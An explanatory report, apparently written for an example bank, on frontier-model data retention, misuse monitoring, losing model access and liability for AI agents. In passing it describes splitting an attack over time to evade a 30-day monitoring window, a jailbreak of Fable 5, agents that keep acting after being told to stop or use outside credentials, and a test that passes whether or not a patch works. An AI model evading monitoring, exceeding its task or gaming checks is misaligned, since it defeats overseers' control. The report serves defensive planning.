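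Attackers can also split a task into innocent-looking parts. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, describes someone who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and, in a later one, about remote access or what security tools can detect. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) mentions a real operation against roughly 50 organisations, in which an agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

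An agent can produce a suspicious pattern even when no attacker is involved. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives the example of an agent that keeps acting after someone has told it to stop. Each later step may look harmless to a system that has no record of that instruction.

These examples are good reasons to keep records, but they don't show that the provider has to hold them, or for how long. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic never argued for 30 days in particular, only for "a meaningful period of time". An attacker who knows the limit can plan around it, for example by splitting a task into six parts and sending them 12 days apart, so that no 30-day window contains more than three.

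### From the 30-day rule to customer-held records

Anthropic's data retention rule took effect on 9 June 2026, with the release of Fable 5. It applies to what Anthropic calls "covered models", so far every version of Fable and Mythos from 5 to 5.2. By default, Anthropic stores prompts and outputs for at least 30 days and then deletes them automatically, unless a safety investigation or a legal duty requires it to keep them longer. Its staff can't normally read them. If an automated system flags a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers may open it. A log they can't alter records each time they do.

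Most customers noticed no change, because Anthropic already stored their data. The retention rule overrode the agreements of customers with zero data retention (ZDR). These customers could keep ZDR for older models, but only in workspaces without access to Fable or Mythos.

Many of these customers accepted the security argument but still couldn't use the models. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports companies saying that adding another "trusted data vendor" meant notifying all their customers and updating contracts. Many must also follow rules about who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports. They could accept human review of suspicious conversations if the reviewers were their own employees.

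In a risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that its data retention rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't follow, but that the rule was essential for detecting attacks that span many requests. OpenAI announced on 19 August that it would continue to offer zero data retention (ZDR) for its most advanced models. On 1 September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which lets customers store the records themselves, and on 23 November it released an early version.

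Anthropic also let eligible customers use Fable with ZDR until EFS was ready. This is hard to reconcile with the August report, because for those customers Anthropic temporarily gave up the stored records it had called essential. It may have judged that large, known companies pose little risk, or been unwilling to lose their business. Its real-time filters and usage policy still apply to these customers, but the filters can't replace a check across many requests.

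### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

Suppose the bank turns on every part of EFS. A suspicious series of requests would then go through these steps:

1. The bank's agents call the model. Their prompts and the model's outputs go into the bank's own cloud storage, where the bank must keep them for 30 days.
2. The bank encrypts the records with its own keys, decides which employees may open them and logs every access. Anthropic says that neither it nor the cloud company keeps a copy after the transfer.
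3. Automated systems scan the records for signs of serious misuse. They look for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, for stolen credentials, and for agents that exceed their users' intentions, for example by breaking into an internal database.
4. If a system finds something, it creates a "Safety Case", an alert that contains neither prompts nor responses. The bank's security team collects it from storage or receives it through an API, and can pass it to the software it uses for other security alerts.
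5. An employee of the bank opens the related records, investigates and decides what to do.

Anthropic also gets an alert, but Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that the company can't open the related data. She describes the checks as occasional 15-minute scans by Anthropic software that the cloud service runs. The bank should ask how much past activity each scan covers, since this determines which slow attacks it can find.

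The bank's keys prevent people at Anthropic and the cloud company from reading the records, provided the system works as described. The scanner can still read them, as it must to find anything in them. If the bank withdrew the scanner's access to the keys, the monitoring would stop, so the bank should find out beforehand whether it would also lose access to the model.

Customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are three separate options. If a bank turns on only the first, its records may be in its own cloud, but Anthropic's staff might still be able to review them. Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but the cloud company bills the customer for storing, reading, writing and moving the data.

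### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI's filters for customers with zero data retention (ZDR) used to check each interaction separately. In September 2026, OpenAI began rolling out Private Safety Processing, which extends the automated checks across related interactions. For ZDR customers, the text stays on infrastructure that the customer controls. When OpenAI announced the system, it was also developing a version in which OpenAI stores the text, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds.

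When the system finds a risk, the customer receives a full alert, while OpenAI sees only the risk's category and severity, which it uses to decide whether to act against the account. The customer can investigate in its own records and may send OpenAI some of the text if it wants to appeal. The one exception to the promise that no OpenAI employee sees content is an image the system flags as apparent child sexual abuse material, which OpenAI keeps for manual review because US law requires providers to report such material.

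Zero data retention (ZDR) does not cover every OpenAI feature. According to documentation summarised in Arkolith's *OpenAI Keeps Zero Data Retention for Frontier Models*, stored conversations, uploaded files, batch jobs and several other features follow separate storage rules. If an agent sends data to an outside tool, that tool's owner decides how long to keep it. The bank's patching agent could run under ZDR and still leave a copy of the payments code in a file store.

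The provider's computers have to process the text in readable form, even if they delete it a second later. OpenAI is testing a product called Private Inference that would hide prompts and answers from OpenAI even during processing. It uses confidential computing, which processes data in an isolated hardware environment with access controls that others can verify. According to *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026), only a small group of companies had access in November, and OpenAI had given no date for a wider release.

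The arrangements differ mainly in what the provider can learn after it has answered a request:

| Arrangement | Where the text stays | What the provider can still see |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's default for covered models | With Anthropic or the cloud company, for at least 30 days | Automated systems read it; approved staff may read flagged conversations |
| Anthropic's temporary ZDR | Nowhere at the provider after processing | What its filters detect while the request is running |
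| Anthropic's EFS, all options on | In the customer's cloud, for 30 days | An alert, without the text |
| OpenAI's ZDR with Private Safety Processing | On infrastructure the customer controls | The alert's category and severity; flagged images of apparent child abuse |

### Who should hold the records

The argument for leaving records with the provider is strongest when the customer is the one misusing the model. If a front company passes the vetting and uses a restricted model for break-ins, EFS sends the detailed alert to the people responsible, who are unlikely to investigate themselves. Anthropic also gets an alert and can close the account, but it can't read what the company did or identify the victims to warn them. A provider that holds every customer's records can also connect accounts, which helps when a thief spreads an attack over credentials stolen from five companies and each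 company has only a fifth of the evidence.

However, 30 days of prompts from thousands of companies would be an attractive target for thieves. The example bank's prompts would include its source code and a list of flaws it hasn't fixed yet. Anthropic protects retained data and logs access to it, but its controls have failed before, for example when outsiders used a contractor's credentials to reach Mythos. Almost all of the stored conversations would also belong to people who have done nothing wrong.

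In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who works for OpenAI, disputes the idea that safety requires broad visibility into users' data. The paper argues that encryption, confidential computing and remote attestation (a way for a computer to prove which software it is running) can improve both safety and privacy. Tetali may be right about the technology, but OpenAI sells products based on it.

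CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) quotes a more sceptical analyst, Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research. He considers OpenAI's design workable, since security teams have relied on indirect signals for a generation, but thinks it will be hard to verify. He adds that no system can detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information. In August he saw the two providers disagreeing over evidence, with Anthropic wanting enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI kept only the alert and left the investigation to the customer. By November Anthropic was offering much the same arrangement as OpenAI.

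Customer-held records seem the better choice for an established bank with a security team and a regulator. The provider already knows who the bank is, and the bank has strong reasons to pursue a thief or a rogue employee. This arrangement would be harder to justify for a new testing firm with ten employees and no regulator.

### Checks before sending data

The bank must first check whether the retention rule applies to the model it wants. The rule doesn't cover ordinary use of Claude Opus, but Anthropic requires data retention for everyone in its Cyber Verification Program, which also includes Opus and Sonnet models. However, an organisation with an exemption for Fable or Mythos may use all the programme's models with zero data retention, but only for internal work. If the bank later sells a defensive product built on its restricted access, it must turn retention on for that product.

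Anthropic may change or withdraw the temporary zero data retention (ZDR) arrangement, so the bank shouldn't promise its clients anything that depends on it. The bank should also keep Fable and Mythos in separate workspaces, because on Anthropic's own platform, turning on retention in one workspace affects everything that runs there but leaves ZDR in place in the others.

The cloud platform changes the answer again:

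| Where the bank buys Claude | Retention by default | EFS in November 2026 | Cyber Verification Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic directly, or Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic holds the data; the bank sets retention for each workspace | In beta | Available |
| Amazon Bedrock | Data stays in AWS, according to Anthropic | In beta; AWS runs the safeguards | Only with EFS |
| Google Cloud Agent Platform | Data stays in Google Cloud | In beta; Google runs the safeguards | Available once the bank turns on data sharing with Anthropic |
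| Microsoft Foundry | The bank sets retention for each Azure subscription | Not yet available | Available |

Amazon Bedrock needs the most care. A bank that buys Claude only through Bedrock can't use the verification programme without EFS, even if Anthropic has approved its application. Anthropic's instructions still treat EFS as not yet available, so the bank should ask whether access to the beta is enough. It should also ask AWS where retained data goes. Anthropic says the data stays in AWS, but this seems to conflict with AWS's warning about its security boundary. If a bank chose Google's platform to keep its data away from Anthropic, the programme's data-sharing setting would defeat that purpose.

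A corporate customer's contract with the bank may also list every company that can store the customer's data, or require notice before the bank adds one. EFS can avoid adding Anthropic as a storage vendor, but the model still processes the data. If the contract forbids sending payment files to any outside company, that restriction applies regardless of who stores the log.

Data protection law applies to records in the bank's own storage too. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the bank needs a legal basis for keeping personal data and may not keep it longer than its purpose requires. It must also be able to find a person's data if they ask for a copy. Apeksha Kaushik of the research firm Gartner told CBINEWS that systems like OpenAI's may help companies comply with privacy law, depending on the details and on what regulators say. The bank's data protection officer should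 see a diagram of the actual data flow, including the country where the data is stored, because a product page isn't enough to establish compliance.

Legal privilege keeps communications between lawyers and clients out of an opponent's hands, but it can sometimes be lost if outsiders see them. The bank's lawyers should therefore avoid any arrangement that lets the provider's staff read flagged conversations. Even if review is fully automated, an alert from the legal department's workspace could lead one of the bank's own security analysts to open privileged documents. The bank can send those alerts to a lawyer cleared to read them.

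Health data has separate terms. The US health privacy law, HIPAA, requires healthcare providers and health plans to have a business associate agreement with companies that handle patient data for them. Anthropic lists the configurations in which customers with such an agreement may use covered models. If the bank's staff health plan wants to use an agent on medical claims, it has to check that list, because neither ZDR nor EFS by itself brings a model under the agreement.

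The bank can easily overlook agents that run on a supplier's account. The one that summarises its bug reports runs on the ticketing company's account, so the bank's own retention settings don't apply to it. Anthropic allows some products built on Claude to pass zero data retention (ZDR) on to their business customers. The bank has to ask the ticketing company whether its product is one of them, and whether the company itself keeps the prompts.

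### Investigating the alerts

When records and alerts go to the customer, the customer also takes on much of the monitoring work. Help Net Security notes that regulated firms now need staff to handle the alerts, and Gogia makes the same point about OpenAI's customers.

The work of reviewing alerts depends mostly on the number of false alarms. Suppose the bank has 40,000 sessions a month and four of them involve real misuse. If the monitoring catches three of the four and wrongly flags 0.2 percent of the harmless sessions, the bank receives 83 alerts, of which 80 are false. Reviewing them at 40 minutes each takes 55 hours a month. These rates are invented, and Anthropic gave none in its announcement. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* likewise found few details on how OpenAI's system would handle false positives.

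The red team could add many more. If each of its 62 testers writes one authorised exploit on each of 20 working days, the monitoring will cover 1,240 sessions a month in which someone really is developing an attack. The bank should ask whether the system takes the access tier into account. Whether or not it does, the bank can attach the approved test's number to every run. An investigator can then check the target against the authorisation in a few minutes, and a tester who asks for exploits in software the bank doesn't own will stand out. The investigator shouldn't report to the head of the red team.

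Each kind of alert needs a different first response. If an alert suggests a stolen credential, the on-call employee revokes the credential before reading any transcripts. If an agent seems to have left its task, she uses the stop procedure. If she suspects an insider, she first copies the records to a place the suspect can't reach. If the bank deletes its records after 30 days and the flagged session is 25 days old, she has only five days to copy them.

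The records need protection as soon as the bank stores them. They may contain working exploits, passwords pasted into prompts and descriptions of unpatched flaws, so no agent should have permission to read them. The bank should also configure the storage so that nobody can delete a record during its first 30 days. Otherwise, a tester with administrator rights could remove the evidence of her own requests.

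The bank also has to decide in advance who may show prompts to the provider. If OpenAI restricts the account because of an alert, sending it the conversation may be the quickest way to clear up a mistake. But the conversation could include a client's payment data, which the bank chose zero data retention (ZDR) to protect. An engineer under pressure to restore access shouldn't decide alone whether to send it.

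## Preparing for refusals, substituted models and loss of access

If OpenAI restricts the example bank's account because of an alert, the patching agent stops working. The agent could also stop, or keep working but less well, for reasons unrelated to alerts. The bank needs to find out quickly which kind of failure has occurred, because an engineer can fix some kinds in minutes but nobody at the bank can fix others.

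### Six kinds of failure

| Failure | What the bank notices | Who can fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked request | One task fails while others continue | An engineer, by doing the task another way |
| Answer from a fallback model | An answer arrives, perhaps a worse one | An engineer, after checking which model gave it |
| Expired or misconfigured approval | Restricted requests fail or get standard safeguards | The bank's administrator for the provider account |
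| Retired model | Every request for that model fails from an announced date | The agent's owner, by moving it before that date |
| Withdrawal by the provider | A company, account or country loses access | The provider, perhaps after an appeal |
| Government order | Many customers lose access at once | The government |

A misconfigured approval is easy to mistake for a refusal. When a request to GPT-6 Cyber fails, OpenAI tells customers to check that Daybreak Red is on for the project, that the key belongs to that project and that the request comes from an allowlisted address. A project with zero data retention also needs Private Safety Processing. Exceeding Anthropic's seat limit suspends access for the whole team, but the bank's own administrator can fix this too.

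An organisation approved for reduced refusals can lose them when it moves an agent to a newer model, even though its approval hasn't changed. If a program relies on the older OpenAI models' default access level, it gets only standard safeguards on GPT-6.1 Terra. The agent keeps running but more of its requests fail, and the engineers may wrongly blame the new model.

A model's retirement should cause the least trouble, since the bank knows the date. OpenAI will remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API on 1 February 2027 and advises customers to move to the most capable cyber model available to them. Daybreak Red customers can use GPT-5.6 Cyber without further approval, but a bank that wants GPT-6 Cyber should apply early enough to test its agents on it before February.

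### Answers from a fallback model

When Fable 5.2 blocks a cyber security request, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Claude Opus 5 answers blocked biology requests, according to Help Net Security. In Anthropic's early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 percent fewer requests than Fable 5.1, including about 60 percent fewer in cyber security and 40 percent fewer in biology.

Anthropic measured the 60 percent fall in its own applications, so agents that call the model through the API may see a different change. The figure also doesn't show which requests now get through. If Fable 5.1 blocked 30 of the bank's 400 security tasks, a 60 percent fall would leave 12 blocked. Those 12 would probably include the seven tasks that need a working exploit, because Fable 5.2 blocks exploit writing on purpose.

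A switch to a fallback model is harder to notice in the middle of an agent's run than in a chat. Suppose the patching agent is on step 12 of fixing the file-import routine and asks for a test that triggers the flaw. A classifier blocks the request, and Opus 4.8 writes the test instead. The test is too weak to trigger the flaw, so it passes whether or not the patch works, and the agent closes the ticket. Anthropic notifies users when it blocks a request, but this run is happening overnight, when nobody is reading notifications.

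The software around the agent should therefore record which model produced each step, and hold a ticket for review if a fallback model contributed to it. The bank should also find out whether its software receives a substitute answer automatically or only an error. Counting a test as evidence only if it fails on the unpatched code would catch the weak test, whichever model wrote it.

### Retesting an agent on its substitute

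The bank's test results may not hold if the agent runs on a different model. The substitute may use the same tools differently, misread instructions the first one followed, or refuse different requests. Even a small drop in accuracy matters over a long run. If the substitute gets 97 percent of steps right instead of 99, and errors are independent, the patching agent's flawed runs rise from 91 to 228 a month.

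Published tests show such differences between real models. Anthropic measured how many of 1,829 previously published vulnerabilities its models could rediscover. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6 percent and Opus 5.5, with safeguards disabled, found 81.3 percent, a difference of about 150 vulnerabilities. Neither figure measures how well the model would do on the bank's private code, but they are a good reason not to assume one model will find what another does.

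A weaker substitute isn't necessarily safer. In Anthropic's sandbox test, Mythos 5.1 used outside credentials or files in 21 percent of scenarios, compared with 3.1 percent for Mythos 5.2. If the bank went back one version during an emergency, its agent could be both less capable and more likely to use a forgotten token.

The bank already returns an agent to read-only access when its model changes. To avoid doing this during an emergency, it can test the substitute model beforehand and set a separate permission ceiling for it. The tests could use 100 old findings whose correct fixes the bank knows, a bug report with a hidden instruction, and a deletion that the permissions should block. If the substitute passes for drafting patches but fails for triage, the bank uses it only for drafts.

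### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department ordered it to stop foreign nationals from using them. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, but its other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available.

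US citizens lost access too because Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time. Chamberlain Hrdlicka, a US law firm, points out that the effect would have been much smaller if Anthropic had collected that information. The bank knows its employees' nationalities, but that wouldn't have helped in June, since Anthropic switched the models off for everyone.

The order named only the two newer models, and some of the roughly 200 organisations with access to the older Mythos Preview kept it. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cisco and Dragos, an industrial security company, confirmed they could still use it. Heise online's *Anthropic's AI Mythos*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the EU's cyber security agency, ENISA, was among those that lost access. However, Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access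 to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* describes ENISA as negotiating the scope of its access for months from late May, so it may have had little access to lose at that point.

Access came back in stages. On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) quotes the letter, which exempted the listed organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement. The quoted passage doesn't mention contractors or foreign subsidiaries, so a listed company would still have had to ask about them.

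The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on Anthropic's own platforms on 1 July. Anthropic promised in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) to restore it on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry as quickly as possible, but gave no date. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved US organisations for longer. ENISA eventually got access to Mythos 5, but not to the newer version 5.1. An organisation planning for another suspension should not assume that all its access will return on the day the government lifts an order.

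### The dispute over the jailbreak

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, which is known as jailbreaking. Anthropic says the researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. It also says that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration.

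David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, described the danger as much greater. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) recounts that Sacks said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Amazon hasn't published its report, so outsiders can't settle the matter. According to heise online, a security researcher who said she had seen the report thought the order was disproportionate. Anthropic's comparison with other models is the most specific evidence available, but Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a commercial interest in the result.

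Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. An agent tested in the three days before the suspension could therefore behave differently on 1 July, even though the model had the same name. The bank should rerun its tests after a suspension as well as before switching to a substitute.

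### The order's legal basis

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. The letter takes effect without the public consultation that normally precedes a new rule. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the use of export controls on AI models and on access to them unprecedented.

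Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two provisions cited in the letter. 15 C.F.R. § 744.22 restricts exports for military intelligence uses in specified countries, including China and Russia, and 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1) allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in countries of concern might deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). That reason doesn't obviously explain why the order also covered foreigners from every other country.

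Under US export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". Fable 5 users send prompts and get answers, but never see the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) or its source code. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency responsible for these rules, wrote in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

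The government could reply that a foreign company can collect enough of a model's answers to train a competing one, so access gives away part of the technology. Rozenshtein considers the legal framework plausible on its face, but notes that export controls haven't traditionally covered foreigners' use of software over the internet. In January, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted whether the existing law was enough.

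By the time a lawsuit challenged the order on 23 June, customers had been without the models for 11 days, so even a strong legal argument would have done little to reduce the bank's backlog. The bank also can't count on a long government review to give it warning. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that such letters don't necessarily go through the interagency process used for licences, according to S&P Global (2026).

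### Withdrawal by a provider

A provider can also end access for its own reasons. On 28 August 2026, in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI announced that it intended to end access to its models for Cursor, which makes the coding agent that PocketOS used. OpenAI proposed 12 November as the shut-off date, giving Cursor and its customers 76 days to prepare. A bank whose developers use OpenAI's models through Cursor would have to find another way to access them, even though the bank had broken no rule and had no part in the acquisition.

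A company may also lose access in only some of its offices. heise online reports that Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase cut off their Hong Kong staff from Anthropic's models, reportedly because of Anthropic's terms of use. Goldman's licence agreement prohibits use in Greater China. If the bank's night shift works in Hong Kong, its plan for handling findings has a gap every night, even when the model is available everywhere else.

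The bank should list the events that allow each provider to withdraw access, such as a breach of the usage policy, a change of ownership or work in an excluded country. For each event, it needs to know how much notice it would get and whether it could appeal. It should ask its software suppliers the same questions, since they may depend on a provider that the bank has no contract with.

### An 18-day suspension at the bank

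Suppose 40 findings arrive at the bank every day, weekends included. The agents normally handle all 40, but staff working without them can handle only 15. A suspension as long as the one in June, 18 days from the order to its lifting, leaves

**(40 − 15) × 18 = 450 unhandled findings.**

The backlog remains when access to the model is restored, because the agents still have 40 new findings to handle each day. Staff can clear it in another 30 days if they keep handling 15 old findings a day, but it stays at 450 if they go back to their usual jobs. An organisation that waited 90 days for access would have 2,250 unhandled findings and need 150 days to clear them.

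These sums give all findings equal weight, but the bank can put the dangerous ones first. If six of the 40 daily findings are serious, staff who can handle 15 a day can fix all six and handle nine others. Someone has to read all 40 to sort them, though, which takes 3 hours and 20 minutes a day at five minutes each. The estimate of 15 a day has to allow for that time.

The sums also depend on ordinary scanners continuing to produce findings. If the bank also uses the suspended model to find flaws, the queue may stay short during the suspension because flaws are going undiscovered. The bank would then need to rescan the affected code once it regains access to the model.

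Now suppose the bank has a second model, with which agents and staff together handle 32 findings a day. How much this helps depends on when the bank can start using it:

| Preparation | During the suspension | Backlog after 18 days |
|---|---|---|
| No second model | Staff handle 15 a day throughout | 450 |
| Second model approved but untested | 15 a day for five days of tests, then 32 a day | 229 |
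| Second model approved and tested | 15 on the first day, then 32 a day | 161 |
| Application begins on the first day and takes two weeks | 15 a day for 14 days of review and four of testing | 450 |

Early approval makes the greatest difference in this example. Testing in advance keeps another 68 findings from piling up and removes the temptation to skip the tests when the queue is growing.

### Preparations and their costs

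The bank could choose an older model from the same provider as its first backup. In June, a customer with an agent already tested on Opus 4.8 could have switched to it without a new contract. This option requires little beyond testing, but it doesn't help if the provider closes the bank's account. A second provider covers that case, but the bank would have to submit another application, meet another set of security conditions and review where its data goes again.

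The bank has to repeat its tests whenever either provider changes its model. Anthropic released three versions of Fable between June and November, a rate of about six a year. If the bank spends 30 hours testing each version, a second provider that releases as often adds 180 hours a year. The bank can reduce this by using the second model for only two or three essential tasks.

Before an agent switches models, somebody also has to check what it is allowed to do with the data. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to review customer commitments, data restrictions and validation procedures before moving work to another model. The law firm also recommends searching for aliases and routing rules that still point to the suspended model, and recording when access ended and which model replaced it. An alias that always selects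 the newest model deserves particular attention, because it could have moved the bank's agents to Fable 5 on 9 June and left them without a model on 12 June.

Saved state lets a person or another model continue an interrupted run. For each ticket, the bank stores the goal, the files changed, the test results and any pending approvals somewhere that doesn't depend on the provider. The record must also show whether each outside action succeeded, failed or has an unknown result. Otherwise, the substitute might release a patch twice, or assume that a release went through when it didn't. Keeping these records takes engineering time, and the bank has to protect another store of information about unpatched flaws.

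The manual procedure should tell staff how to sort findings, who can approve a fix and which work can wait. Staff also need to stay able to do the work, because if agents handle everything for a year, they may no longer manage 15 findings a day. The bank could give them three findings a day to fix by hand, which would use a fifth of their emergency capacity but keep them in practice and show how fast they currently work.

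A rehearsal can check all of this at once. The bank switches off the main model for a day without warning the team and times how long they take to start the substitute. In the example, a day with staff alone leaves 25 extra findings, which take less than two days' work to clear. That small backlog is worth accepting to find out whether the second provider's credentials have expired or whether only one engineer knows how to change the routing. At least one rehearsal a year should exclude the substitute too, so that staff have to use the manual procedure.

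Contract terms can limit the cost of losing access, though no provider can promise to serve a model after its government forbids it. The bank can ask for:

- notice before the provider retires a model or changes its fallback model
- refunds for days without service, or permission to spend the money on other models
- the right to end a spending commitment after, say, ten days without the model
- time to export stored data if the provider closes the account.

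A smaller customer may not get these terms, or may have to pay more for them. Notice of a model's retirement is probably the easiest to obtain, since the provider has to choose the date anyway. The right to leave early is worth more to a bank that has committed to spend a lot.

### A second provider under the same government

A second US provider protects the bank against a closed account or a technical failure, but much less against a US government order. By the time the Anthropic suspension ended, the government had also asked OpenAI to limit the rollout of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Kessler told Congress that BIS has tools to limit the spread of models if other developers don't follow the process in the president's June 2026 executive order for voluntarily sharing models with the government before release.

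Suppose each provider has a 10 percent chance of a long interruption in a given year. If the causes are independent, the chance that both have one that year is 1 percent. If half the risk comes from government orders that hit both providers together, the chance rises to about 5 percent. These probabilities are invented to illustrate how much a shared cause can reduce the value of a backup. The June order covered only Anthropic's models, so a second US provider would have helped.

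The bank is less likely to lose access to a model that it runs on its own computers, because no provider can switch it off remotely. Reddie notes that models published for download have so far avoided export restrictions, since nobody can realistically contain them after publication. The bank would have to pay for the hardware, supply its own safeguards, and check the model's licence and origin. Its regulator may also have concerns about a Chinese model.

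Such a model might still be good enough for routine work. In Anthropic's tests, Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was among the weaker models that reproduced the findings in Amazon's report. Those vulnerabilities were relatively simple, so the result is little evidence of how the model would handle difficult flaws in an old payments system. The bank could keep a downloaded model for reading its own code and drafting patches, test it on those tasks like any other substitute, and leave exploit work to its human testers until it regains restricted access.

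## Who answers for what an agent does

When a provider suspends a model, the example bank bears most of the loss itself. A working agent that makes a mistake can also harm customers, suppliers and strangers. The bank then has to work out which of its staff were responsible, and whether it owes anything to the people who lost money.

### Four people to name

The bank can't discipline an agent, and nobody can sue one, so the bank needs to name responsible people in advance. For each release by the patching agent, four people share the responsibility:

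| Person | What they decide | What they answer for |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's owner | Which tools, permissions and tests the agent has | Faults in the setup, such as a search that covers only one repository |
| The person who delegates the task | What the agent should do, and with what scope | A task that was unsuitable or badly described |
| The approver | Whether one consequential action goes ahead | Approving something that the evidence in front of her showed to be wrong |
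| The executive who accepts the remaining risk | Whether the bank runs the agent at all, and with how much staff and money | The harm that the bank knew its controls would let through |

The owner bears most of the responsibility for the salary accident, because the owner gave the agent a search tool that didn't cover the scheduled jobs. If the owner had asked for money to extend the search and the executive had refused, the executive would bear most of the responsibility. The approver saw only a search result that appeared to justify the deletion.

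If the approver had 600 requests that day and 45 seconds for each, her name in the log is mostly evidence of how the bank organised her work. The bank may still be tempted to blame her because her name is next to the action. An outsider will usually sue the bank rather than the approver, since employers are generally liable for mistakes their employees make at work. The outsider's lawyers could cite the 45 seconds per request as evidence against the bank.

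The executive should sign a short statement of the risk that remains. On the assumptions used earlier, it might state that about 14 flawed releases a month will get past the checks, that engineers can roll most of them back within minutes, and that one of them could stop salary payments. The statement should expire after six months or when the model changes. Someone without a budget shouldn't sign it, because they can't reduce the risk they are accepting.

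This statement doesn't affect outsiders' rights. The worker whose salary is late never accepted any risk, and she could use the statement to show that the bank foresaw the danger, so some lawyers might prefer not to have one. But a bank with no record of considering the risk would look careless in court, and its executives would know less about what they were running.

### Records for reconstructing an action

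An investigator can only divide responsibility among these people if she can reconstruct what happened. Enterprise AI World's *AI Governance in the Age of Agentic AI* recommends logging every action, tool call and decision point, and warns that human review otherwise becomes a "rubber stamp". For any release, the investigator should be able to find:

- the request that started the run and the delegation behind it
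- the model version that produced each step, including any fallback model
- the text the agent read, and where it came from
- each tool call, with its time and result
- the permissions and settings in force at the time
- what the approver saw, what she answered and how long she took
- what changed in the affected system, according to that system's own log.

The bank can't fill gaps in these records by running the agent again. A model may answer the same prompt differently, and the provider may have retired the version that made the mistake. A web page the agent read may also have changed, so the bank has to store the text as well as the address.

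The bank can test its records once a month. Someone picks an old release they weren't involved in and has one hour to find out who asked for it, who approved it and what the agent had read. If they can't, the bank would probably do no better after a real accident, when people may have left or have reasons to remember things differently.

### Negligence

Someone who has no contract with the bank will often claim negligence. She has to show that the bank owed her a duty to take care, that it took less care than a reasonable organisation would have, and that this caused a loss the law compensates. California's general rule is that everyone is responsible for injuries caused by their "want of ordinary care or skill", as the state's Senate Judiciary Committee summarises it.

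The court judges what the bank's people did, so a mistake by the agent isn't enough to win the case. The claimant needs to identify a failure by those people, such as a token left on a laptop, a missing test or an alert that nobody read. The bank can respond by showing that it took the precautions a careful bank would take.

It is getting harder for a company to argue that nobody could have expected an agent to exceed its task. Hawthorne (2026) notes in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* that leaders of AI companies have recently said that even the most sophisticated safeguards may not stop agents from taking unauthorised actions, and that this may harm third parties. A claimant can cite these statements and published accidents such as the one at PocketOS.

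A worker whose salary arrives late because something went wrong at the bank may still lose a negligence claim, because her loss is purely financial. Courts in many countries are reluctant to award compensation in negligence for such losses, especially when the two sides have no contract. She may do better by claiming from her employer, which owes her the wages whatever happened at the bank.

### Agency law

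In law, an "agent" is a person or company that acts on behalf of another, called the principal. The principal has to honour contracts that the agent makes within the agent's authority. An employer is usually liable for harm that employees cause while doing their jobs, but often not for harm they cause while pursuing their own business.

That last exception is unlikely to help a company whose AI agent does something nobody asked for. *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an article by the US law firm Dickinson Wright, explains why. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of US law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it. The program has no business of its own, so the bank can't claim that the patching agent was acting for itself.

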